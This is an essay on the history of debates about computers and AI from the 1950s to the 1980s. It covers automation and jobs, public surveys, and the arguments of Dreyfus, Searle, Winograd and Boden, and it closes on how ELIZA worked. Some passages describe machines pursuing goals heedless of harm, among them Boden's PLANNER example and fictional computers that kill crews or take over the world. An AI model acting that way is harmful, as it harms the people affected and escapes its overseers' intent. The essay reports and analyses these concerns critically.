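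Wiener replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. He worried instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Leaders might even do this without the machine, by governing with techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as a machine would be. He believed something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where planners were applying game theory, the mathematics of strategy, to military and political conflict.

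Arthur Samuel's objection that machines have no will of their own does not weaken Wiener's argument, since Wiener assumed the same thing. Wiener also gave no date, so events could not refute the argument as they refuted his forecast about jobs. Dubarle's conditions suggest a defence, because a government will find people harder to predict, and so harder to manage, if they know what it is doing and do not defer to it.

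### Technical systems that nobody chooses

In Wiener's account of political power, people use the machines, but the French scholar Jacques Ellul and the American writer Lewis Mumford feared that everyone, including the people at the top, would lose control of the whole system of machines, experts and offices. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) places their work in a period when computers were spreading quickly through American manufacturing, from seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 to 7,500 in 1961.

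Ellul's *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English a decade later. He used "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is efficient, in administration and propaganda as well as in factories. Once people know of a more efficient method, he argued, they are no longer really free to prefer another, and "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy". A firm that keeps its clerks out of kindness may lose its customers to a firm that does not, so managers who each make sensible decisions together produce a society that none of them chose.

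In a 1964 article, Mumford distinguished between two kinds of technology. Democratic technics is centred on people and allows variety, whereas authoritarian technics is centred on the system and requires uniformity. He traced the authoritarian kind back to the builders of the pyramids. Its one serious weakness had always been that it depended on people who might refuse to obey. Mumford thought automation had removed this weakness, so that even the system's own technical and managerial elites could lose control of it. He later called this system the "megamachine". According to Hong, he had been much more hopeful about machines in 1934.

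The difficulty with Ellul's argument is that a method can be efficient only for a particular purpose. Wiener's bottle factory made bottles very efficiently and bankrupted its owner. Somebody has to choose the purpose, and the public can ask who chose it and demand a different one. Ellul could answer that competition determines the purpose, because a firm or an army that pursues a different one will lose. This is a serious point, but it is weaker where a government can impose the same rule on all the competitors, as it does when it limits the working day.

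Mumford believed that people could still choose. He wanted them to cut the system back until it left room for human alternatives, and he liked to illustrate this with a story about the astronaut John Glenn. When the automatic control of Glenn's spacecraft began to fail in orbit, Glenn insisted on steering by hand and sent the message "Let man take over!" But Glenn could take over only because engineers had given the craft manual controls, so the story also counts against the idea that large technical systems inevitably shut people out.

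### An income separate from work

U.S. News & World Report published *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, on 24 February 1964, shortly before his death on 18 March. Wiener said that future machines would take many more jobs. Computers were better at much of the work people were doing, he said, and "we can no longer value a man by the jobs he does". He added that automation was no longer compatible with laissez-faire, because a factory could now easily produce more than its whole market could consume.

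Four days later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum proposing a policy based on similar ideas. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names the memorandum's principal writers as W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. More than thirty people signed it, including the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, the socialist writer Michael Harrington and the chemist Linus Pauling. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", by which the committee meant combining computers with self-regulating machines.

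Most people get the money to buy things from their jobs. The committee argued that cybernated industry could produce almost without limit while employing fewer and fewer people, so the country would be able to make more goods than its people could afford. It thought the link between jobs and incomes had become an obstacle, and wanted society to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right" in place of unemployment pay and welfare. For the transition, it also asked for a large programme of public works, more low-cost housing and a tax on excess profits.

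The weak step in the committee's argument is the claim that demand must fall when wages do. A company that saves money on wages may cut its prices, which leaves customers with more to spend elsewhere, or its owners may spend or invest the profit, which employs other people. The committee's conclusion follows if these effects are too small or too slow, and that depends on the speed of automation and on government policy.

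Critics attacked the committee from several directions. Gilbert Burck's *Fortune* article of October 1964 dismissed it as "offbeat". Burck predicted that people would remember the computer for sustaining American economic growth, not for causing unemployment. On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted most of the committee's diagnosis but denied that capitalism could ever resolve the conflict between abundant goods and disappearing jobs. On the right, Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* summed up the committee's proposal as a demand to pay people who do no work.

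Herbert Simon, one of the optimists, expected more from machines than the committee did. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover an important mathematical theorem, and Burck found him still confident in 1964. Burck also described a program that Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT had built with techniques developed by Simon and Allen Newell. It predicted which shares an investment officer at a bank trust department would buy, and how many of each. Simon had no doubt that machines could do office work, but he still expected full employment.

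His main reason, which he set out in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), was comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain why a country gains from trade even if its partner is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process ten invoices or see four patients, while a person can process one invoice or see two patients. The machine is better at both jobs. If the machine does invoices and the person sees patients, they process ten invoices and see two patients in an hour. If they swap, and the machine goes back to invoices after seeing two patients, they still see two patients but process only six invoices. It therefore pays to employ the person. Simon also expected wages to rise, because machines are much easier to multiply than workers. In a published exchange in 1966 he wrote that the world faced "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable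 abundance".

The arithmetic works because the machine's hours are limited. If the owner can hire another machine for $4 an hour, and it attends to four patients in that time, a person who attends to two cannot earn more than $2 an hour. Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people will have work, but by itself it does not guarantee them a living wage. Wiener meant this when he compared machines to slaves. Whether Simon or Wiener is right about wages depends on how many jobs remain that machines do badly or at high cost.

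The US Congress had meanwhile created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, whose members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, first examined whether machines were replacing labour faster than before. Output per hour of work in the private economy had risen by about 2 per cent a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War, and by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, growth rose less, from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. The commission saw this as a real acceleration, but nothing like the sudden break that the Triple Revolution memorandum had described.

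It blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s and early 1960s on slow growth in demand. Unemployment stays roughly level when

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the total hours people want to work

If output per hour rises by 3.2 per cent a year and the hours people are available to work rise by 1.5 per cent, output has to grow by about 4.7 per cent to keep unemployment from rising. If it grows by only 3 per cent, unemployment rises even if the machines are ordinary. Governments can raise demand by cutting taxes or spending more. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", though it accepted that particular workers and towns would suffer.

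Events over the next few years supported the commission's view. American unemployment fell from almost 7 per cent in 1961 to about 4 per cent in early 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969, while companies went on buying computers. This is good evidence about the machines of the 1960s, but weak evidence about machines that can do almost any job, which Simon expected by 1985 and which did not arrive by then. Although the commission rejected the committee's account of the crisis, its proposals were surprisingly close to the committee's remedy. It recommended a floor under family incomes, public jobs for people who could not find others, and two years of free education after high school.

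### Fiction and "giant brains"

Most people knew the idea of dangerous machines from stories long before they saw a computer. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its artificial workers free people from work, then revolt and kill almost everyone, so the play combines the fear of unemployment with the fear of rebellion. Isaac Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in 1942, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He based many of his plots on the ways such rules can go wrong. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spacecraft's computer kills most of the crew, and in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer takes over the world. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, Ascher (1962) argued that science fiction was more valuable for its concern with the social and moral side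 of technology than for its predictions.

Newspapers and magazines often wrote about real computers in much the same language. Reporters and some specialists called the early machines "electronic brains" or "giant brains". Edmund Berkeley, who had worked with computers in the insurance business, published a popular book in 1949 called *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. In January 1950 *Time* put a computer in a naval officer's cap on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Wiener wrote a more sober account of the coming machine age in 1949 at the invitation of the *New York Times*, but an editor was dissatisfied with his first draft, and the rewritten article never appeared. An independent scholar found it in the MIT archives in 2012, according to the page that reproduces it (Wiener 1949, *The Machine Age*).

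In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore analysed articles on AI from the 1950s to the early 1970s in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, magazines that engineers and scientists read. Writers there borrowed terms from other fields to describe what programs did and tended to treat current failures as problems that would soon disappear. Natale and Ballatore regard the disputes over these claims as part of the myth of the thinking machine, since even hostile articles kept readers considering such a machine as a serious possibility.

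### What the surveys found

Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, organised a national survey of about 3,000 American adults in 1963 and published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. He asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements about computers and found two main groups of statements whose answers tended to go together. One group described the computer as a beneficial tool that helps people in science, business and government. The other described an "awesome thinking machine" that can think as people do and makes them feel inferior. The two groups of answers were largely independent, so people who admired computers as tools were about as likely as anyone else to be uneasy about them as thinking machines.

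The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin used Lee's phrase in the title of a 1993 article, "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine". She compared early press coverage with surveys from later decades, and argued that talk of giant brains had given people an exaggerated idea of computers, and that this idea faded as the machines became familiar. Her explanation is plausible but hard to prove from this evidence. Reporters and readers may both have been reacting to the same remarkable machines, and people who read about giant brains may already have believed in them.

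In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* surveyed about a thousand American adults by telephone. Fifty-four per cent agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40 per cent disagreed. But 75 per cent approved of using computers to store and check credit ratings. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), an article in the magazine *Computer* about a national survey, similarly reported that most Americans believed computers were improving life but that the public had major concerns about them.

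*Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) compared the AFIPS and *Time* figures with those from a 1975 survey by the magazine *Creative Computing*. Only 37 per cent of adults in the magazine's survey thought computers were dehumanising, and 50 per cent disagreed. Ahl took this as a shift towards optimism, but support for computerised credit records had fallen to 64 per cent. The comparison on dehumanisation is also shaky, because the magazine's 843 respondents were in the United States and Germany, and about a third had some education or experience in computing, which was far from typical in 1975.

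The wording of the magazine's questions about work makes some of the answers hard to interpret. Among adults, 71 per cent agreed that computers would replace low-skill jobs and create jobs that need special training. That statement combines two predictions, so both people who feared the first and people who welcomed the second could agree with it. Seventy per cent also agreed that computers would "replace as many jobs as they eliminate". Ahl read this as a belief that computers would create enough new jobs, but "replace" can also mean "take over", so some respondents may have understood the statement differently.

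Privacy also became a prominent concern. *US weighs computers*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1980, reported a Louis Harris poll in which 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life. Slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy, and 80 per cent thought computers made it easier to get hold of confidential information improperly. A question about the quality of life does not measure the same thing as Lee's statements about thinking machines, so these polls cannot show whether fear rose or fell over time. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, complained that most writing on the subject was still polemic and did not try to measure attitudes.

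Newspapers offer a longer record. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each hope or concern.

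Coverage of AI declined from the late 1980s, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply after 2009. Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the whole period, but some worries became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Articles describing AI as making work easier or unnecessary became less common, while those describing it as taking people's jobs increased sharply. Complaints about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common, apart from a late upturn.

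Some of these trends rest on small numbers. Only 231 passages in thirty years mentioned loss of control, and a passage was counted if even one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs selected did not express the concern. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. They also applied a program trained on the newspaper data to posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise in talk of losing control. The trend is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one newspaper, though people who post on Reddit are not representative of the public either.

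For 1956 to 1986, only article summaries were available. Just 40 of these mentioned AI, the first of them in 1977. The first concern about AI and jobs appeared in the early 1980s, about thirty years after Wiener wrote to Reuther. Much of the gap comes from the search terms, because people in the 1950s and 1960s who feared for their jobs talked about "automation" and "computers".

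## The dispute over whether machines can understand

In a 1963 survey, Robert Lee asked Americans whether they agreed that computers could think as people do. Specialists disagreed about this too. Many of them had begun to explain human thought with the same ideas they used to explain computers, so a claim about what a machine could do was often also a claim about people.

Agre, in *Computation and Human Experience*, traces this way of thinking to wartime research on machines such as the servomechanism, a feedback device that kept a gun pointed at its target. Such machines were easy to describe in human terms, and after the war they inspired new psychological theories. Cognitive scientists later proposed that thinking is itself a kind of computation. If so, a computer running the right program should think, and the theory may be wrong about people if nobody can ever write that program.

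The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims. Computationalism is the claim that all thought is computation, and strong AI is the claim that some computation by machines is thought. Neither implies the other. For example, machines might think by computing even if people think in some other way. Whether machines can think has moral consequences, because nobody can betray a thing without thoughts or hurt a thing without feelings.

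The dispute also affects which dangers are worth worrying about. I. J. Good had imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. If some of those activities need an understanding that no program can supply, programmers will never build Good's machine. But people might still give machines work that requires understanding, even though the machines have none.

### Dreyfus's report for RAND

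Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought that both sides of the debate had taken the engineers' claims on trust. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation research institute in California, Dreyfus (1965) complained that philosophers argued about whether robots could love without saying what sort of machine they meant. He asked the more modest question of how far anyone could program a digital computer to do things that children do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. In each field he found early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

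A chess program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board in 1956. Dreyfus wrote that, nine years later, machines had improved only to the point of playing poorly on a full-sized board. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon in 35 moves. The three had said that their unfinished program was good in the opening, and this claim had grown by 1959, when Norbert Wiener told a symposium in New York that machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. Simon had also predicted that a machine would produce an important new theorem by 1967. W. Ross Ashby, the builder of the Homeostat, praised a program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that he said great mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Good had admired the same proof, but Dreyfus found that it went back to Pappus, around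 AD 300.

Machine translation had gone worse. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years and had mostly learned how complicated language is. In pattern recognition, one specialist promised in 1957 that a machine would read a whole printed page at a glance within about two years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary for translation, expected machines to read only very uniform material such as ordinary typescript.

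Dreyfus needed to explain the failures, because missed deadlines are good evidence against the people who set them but do not show that a task is impossible. He proposed that in each field people rely on an ability that no one can reduce to rules.

In chess, Dreyfus called this ability fringe consciousness. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. In checkers, with about seven legal moves, the figure is under 118,000. Yet Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human chess player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. Simon's explanation was that players use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discard unpromising moves. Dreyfus examined a transcript of a player thinking aloud, which begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". The player worked through possible moves one by one,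 but only after noticing this piece, a rook. Dreyfus asked why, if the player had found the rook by unconsciously checking thousands of possibilities, he did not continue unconsciously until he found the best move. Dreyfus thought that the rest of the board had affected how that area looked without the player considering it piece by piece, much as people are dimly aware of a ticking clock and notice it only when it stops.

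This is a good description of what playing chess is like, but Dreyfus's question has a possible answer that the transcript doesn't rule out. A fast process might be good at suggesting moves but bad at checking them, in which case it would make sense to do the checking slowly.

Dreyfus had a stronger argument about problem solving, where he said that people can tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by first ignoring small changes in a formula and concentrating on large ones. To allow this, they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that they had done this themselves before the program began, so the insight was theirs. Arthur Samuel had similarly supplied the list of features for his checkers program.

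People tolerate ambiguity in language. "Stand near me" may mean one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a nuclear test, and people narrow the meaning only as far as they need to. Dreyfus borrowed his best example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know the pen is a playpen, because a box does not fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program could work this out in general. He called the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopaedia "utterly chimerical", since the facts people know are in a sense infinite.

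Dreyfus thought that recognising patterns required all of these abilities. He compared the computer to certain patients with brain injuries, who could identify a triangle only by counting its sides. He concluded that programs could succeed at simple formal tasks and mechanical associations, but that significant progress elsewhere would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example.

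### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, answered Dreyfus at length in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of treating difficulties that Newell and Simon had candidly reported in particular programs as obstacles for every possible program. He also recounted how, in 1967, he had arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game alongside Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

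Greenblatt's program avoided most of the 729 million sequences with a separate routine that picked out plausible moves. If it picked ten of the 30 moves at each step, looking six moves ahead would involve a million sequences. Dreyfus had objected that any such routine would sometimes discard the best move. Papert replied that people miss good moves too, and that Dreyfus kept comparing computers with an imaginary person who never overlooks anything. He found the same mistake in Dreyfus's example of betting on a horse. A machine that used only some of the facts might leave out the horse's allergy to goldenrod, but most people at the racecourse would not know about it.

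Papert's other main complaint was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer a thousand or a million times as large could do. In Papert's words, Dreyfus's theory had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Papert also refused to accept introspection as evidence. How chess feels to a player is weak evidence of how the player's brain works, and weaker evidence of how a machine must work to win. Samuel's checkers program had already shown that a fairly simple procedure could match play that seemed intuitive.

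The game is weaker evidence than it looks. It showed that a program could beat an amateur and that Dreyfus's survey of chess was out of date within two years. It did not show that the program noticed things as people do, and it did not help with translation. But it put Dreyfus in a difficult position, which Papert described well. If Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus had put the limit in the wrong place. If it did not, because it was not world champion or did not think like a person, then the limit could lie beyond most human performance, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluding themselves.

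### Rules, bodies and needs

Dreyfus (1972) expanded his argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in which he still judged further significant progress "extremely unlikely". He now blamed a philosophical tradition going back to Plato, who held that people know something only if they can state it in explicit definitions, so that a cook who works by taste has no real knowledge. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes called reason "nothing but reckoning", and Gottfried Leibniz hoped to settle every controversy by calculation. Dreyfus argued that the digital computer was the machine needed to put this tradition's ideas into practice, and that the difficulties of AI were evidence against them.

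Dreyfus argued that people do not follow formal rules when they think, and that no one can describe human behaviour, however people produce it, in a form that a digital machine can use. These claims are easy to confuse, but the second does not follow from the first. A planet does not solve equations, yet an astronomer can calculate its orbit.

Dreyfus's main new argument was about the body. AI programs began with a store of separate facts and had to work out which were relevant, and they became slower and worse at this as the store grew. According to Dreyfus, people do not have this problem because they never start with separate facts. Their bodies can already find their way around, and their needs make some things matter and leave others in the background. Many of these needs are indefinite until something satisfies them. A man who falls in love did not previously need that particular woman,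 but afterwards he feels that he had lacked her all along. Dreyfus thought no programmer could list such a need as an objective beforehand. He accepted that engineers might one day build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he claimed that they could not do it by programming a digital computer.

### Searle's Chinese room

Dreyfus's case depended on things that computers could not do, but the philosopher John Searle asked what would follow if they could. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, his term for using computers as a tool to study the mind.

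John Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he did not, because it had a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. Rules in English tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another purely by their shapes, and which symbols to pass out of the room in return. He doesn't know it, but the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he sends back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories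 in English, and from outside both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. His argument is roughly this:

1. Searle can carry out the program without understanding Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

The most common objection, which Searle associated with researchers at Berkeley, is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

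John McCarthy was not persuaded, and in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) he called the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle's answer does not rule out two minds in one head, though the idea is odd. Searle argued that if the man does not understand, no part of him can, but this kind of inference often fails. For example, the fact that a car is not made of rubber does not mean that its tyres aren't.

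Searle had a better answer to the idea of a second mind. He argued that the only reason to believe in it is that the answers come out right, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough. The English speaker knows that the story is about hamburgers, whereas the Chinese process, as Searle described it, only produces one squiggle after another. His answer shows that the systems reply is unproved, though not that it is false. Searle also relied on how obvious the case seems, and it may seem obvious because readers imagine such a small process. If a program needed 100 billion steps of arithmetic to choose one word, a man doing one step a second would take over 3,000 years, and it is hard to judge reliably what such a process would understand.

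Searle held that only machines can think, because brains are machines, though people often remember his argument as a proof that machines cannot think. He thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that an artificial machine would need equivalent powers. But he did not say which powers these are, so his argument provides no way to test a machine for them. Marvin Minsky thought that the first computers still influenced such doubts. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he recalled that engineers had built those machines for enormous numerical calculations and had regarded them as mindless.

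### Breakdown and background

Terry Winograd was harder for AI researchers to dismiss, because he had written one of their most admired programs, SHRDLU, which carried out typed English instructions about toy blocks on a simulated table. He later lost faith in the approach, and the journalist John Markoff, quoted in the strategy+business article *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd*, called him "the first high-profile deserter from the world of AI". Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, set out an alternative in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which used philosophy to rethink the design of everyday computer systems, including those in offices.

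Winograd and Flores took their central idea from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. People usually use familiar equipment without thinking about it. A typist writing a letter pays no attention to the keyboard until a key sticks, and then notices it as an object with parts. Winograd and Flores called such a moment a breakdown. In a passage reproduced on the website Techsty, they said that breakdowns are useful because they show people, perhaps for the first time, what their practices and equipment are like.

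This creates a problem for anyone who wants to put human knowledge into a program. Designers can write down only what they or their informants have noticed, and people do not notice much of what they rely on until something goes wrong. A hospital program, for example, might have a rule that cancels treatment when a patient misses two appointments. A clerk would never apply the rule to a patient who was upstairs in the same hospital after an operation, but might not think to mention this exception, since it hardly seems like knowledge. Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, made the related point that designers of expert systems work from descriptions of actions, which differ from the actions themselves.

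Designers can add a rule for each exception they discover, but Winograd and Flores would have expected them to keep finding new ones. They wanted designers to expect breakdowns and to build tools that help people deal with them, instead of machines that imitate human understanding. They complained that computers which treat knowledge as the manipulation of facts offer "only impoverished possibilities" for enlarging human understanding (quoted on the blog Daily Improvisation in *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?*, 2017). In a later essay, *Thinking machines*, Winograd wrote that he now saw more truth in the criticisms of AI than in the enthusiastic predictions.

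### Boden's defence of computational psychology

Margaret Boden, who taught philosophy and psychology at the University of Sussex, thought critics of AI should have directed their objections at behaviourism instead. For decades behaviourist psychologists had tried to explain people through stimuli and responses, without referring to purposes or beliefs. Boden (1977), in *Social implications of intelligent machines*, argued that computational models were "markedly more human" than behaviourist ones. A program that interprets its input does so through its own internal model of the world, so two programs can respond differently to the same input. A planning program represents possible actions and chooses among them according to a goal. Psychologists who use such programs as models have to describe how a situation appears to someone and what that person is trying to do, which behaviourists had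 avoided.

Boden took seriously the fear that a mechanical view of human beings could harm them. The psychotherapist Rollo May had warned that modern people were losing their sense of responsibility for their own actions. Boden explained in computational terms why this would matter. A planning program decides what to do by using its representation of what it can do. If people likewise use a picture of themselves when they choose, those who stop picturing themselves as able to choose will choose badly or not at all. She thought AI could make this worse, but only because most people mistakenly assumed that a mechanism could not have purposes. She therefore wanted AI researchers to tell the public that a sufficiently complex mechanism could be purposive and subjective.

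Boden's most attractive example came from Papert's work with children, who learned to write programs that steered a small drawing robot called a turtle. When a drawing went wrong, the child looked for the bug. Boden hoped that children who learned this way would ask how to get better at something instead of deciding they were no good at it.

Boden's argument is effective against the claim that AI must reduce people to clockwork. It is weaker against Searle, who could agree that programs are good models of purposes but deny that they have any, just as a much-improved model of the weather still produces no rain. It would not satisfy Dreyfus either, who thought that a goal in a program was a poor copy of a human concern. But Searle and Dreyfus needed to show that computational psychology left something out, and Boden could fairly reply that behaviourism had left out much more.

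### What the critics feared

None of these critics expected machines to become superior to people and take control. Dreyfus wrote that the risk was "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings". He believed that human nature could change, and that people who thought of themselves as digital devices might gradually come to behave like them. Winograd and Flores held that people who design tools also design ways of living, so an office system built on the idea that all communication is the transfer of information could lead its users to see it that way too. Both claims could be true whether or not the machines work well. Joseph Weizenbaum went further and argued that the machines' ability was irrelevant.

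The other fear was that people would trust machines that lacked common sense. Dreyfus's account of human concerns helps to explain Wiener's bottle factory. He quoted the pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe, who said that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Someone must give a machine its exact objective in advance, but a manager who has never thought about unsaleable bottles will see that they matter once they start to fill the yard. On this view, the factory machine ruins its owner because it lacks the background that would let anyone else notice that something is wrong.

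Boden, who defended AI, described the same danger in a programming language called PLANNER. If all the methods that a programmer recommended failed, a PLANNER program could try any other method it had that matched the goal. She compared it to a distraught parent who will do anything to stop a baby screaming and succeeds "appallingly well". She wrote that a person has to be distraught to ignore the harm, but a program may have no information about it. She recommended that programmers write programs that people can read and correct, let a program compare the effects of different methods before it chooses one, and avoid tricks that make it seem more human than it is. She mentioned a program that questioned patients about stomach ulcers and kept reminding them that it was a machine. Many of them found it friendlier than a doctor.

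Papert shared some of the critics' concern. He wrote that he sympathised with people who feared that computers threatened their values and self-image, but thought that bad arguments about what machines could not do would leave them unprepared. People who feel safe because they believe computers will never play chess or translate Russian have no plan for when computers do.

### Performance and understanding

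Dreyfus made testable claims about performance, and most have turned out to be wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after the date Simon had set. Computers now read print of almost any design, and an ordinary chatbot can explain why the box was in a playpen. The theorem Simon had predicted took longer. A computer checked many of the cases in the 1970s proof that four colours are enough for any map, but mathematicians devised that proof. By 2026 AI systems were themselves proving conjectures that had long been open.

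Simon's predicted dates were still wrong by decades, so Dreyfus was right about the pace and about the methods of his day. Deep Blue won mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions, which Dreyfus had said people do not do. Systems that handle language well learned from examples, without anyone writing rules for the meaning of "pen". Bar-Hillel had said, in a remark Dreyfus quoted with approval, that only machines that could learn in a sophisticated sense would ever translate consistently well. One could therefore argue that Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI and that the field succeeded by abandoning it.

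Part of Dreyfus's argument therefore still holds. People probably cannot write down everything they know as rules and facts, and researchers who tried made slow progress. But his conclusion was about digital computers, which the new systems also run on. Every step of their computation is formal, even though no one can say what most of the steps mean. Much of their training was on text, and they have no human bodies or needs. Papert's objection about size has held up better than anything else in the exchange, because today's machines have far more than a million times the capacity of those Dreyfus studied. Dreyfus's record shows why McCarthy was reasonable to ask critics for proof before they declared a task impossible.

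No such result can refute Searle, because he already assumed that the room's answers were perfect. A better chatbot only makes his example more realistic. Even if an AI system's proof is correct and new, he could still say that the system understands "exactly nothing". Those who accept the systems reply can say just as consistently that the system understands the theorem. People used to ask the question about an imaginary program, and now they ask it about programs they use every day.

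For the same reason, Searle's argument is little help with the danger of misplaced trust. The room he describes answers as well as a native speaker, so a lack of understanding in his sense would not make a machine unreliable. If a medical program recommends a dangerous treatment because it has missed something obvious, that is a failure of performance, and doctors can look for such failures without settling what understanding is. His argument also offers no protection against a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal, since such a machine need not understand what it is doing. The argument matters much more to what people owe machines, because nobody can wrong a chatbot unless it has thoughts or feelings of its own.

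## Weizenbaum and the tasks machines should not be given

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should not give certain tasks to machines, even if machines could do them. He came to this view after seeing how people reacted to a program he had written, which understood nothing and whose workings he could explain completely. He thought people could decide such questions about computers without first settling whether machines understand anything.

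### How ELIZA worked

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that conversed in English. A user typed a remark on a typewriter connected to a large computer at MIT, and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum named it after Eliza Doolittle in *Pygmalion* because a teacher could keep improving its speech. The program searched each remark for keywords and built a reply from the words around them, without any store of facts about the world.

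Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me." The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords, which in the largest version so far had about 50 entries. "You" is a keyword, and it comes with a list of decomposition rules, which are patterns that a sentence may or may not fit. One of them is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, so the program splits it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Each pattern has its own reassembly rules for making a reply, such as

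(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 means "put the third part here". The program prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "admire" or a nonsense word in exactly the same way. If the user had typed only "It seems that you hate", the pattern would have failed for lack of a "me", and the program would have tried others. The last one, (0 YOU 0), fits any sentence that contains "you".

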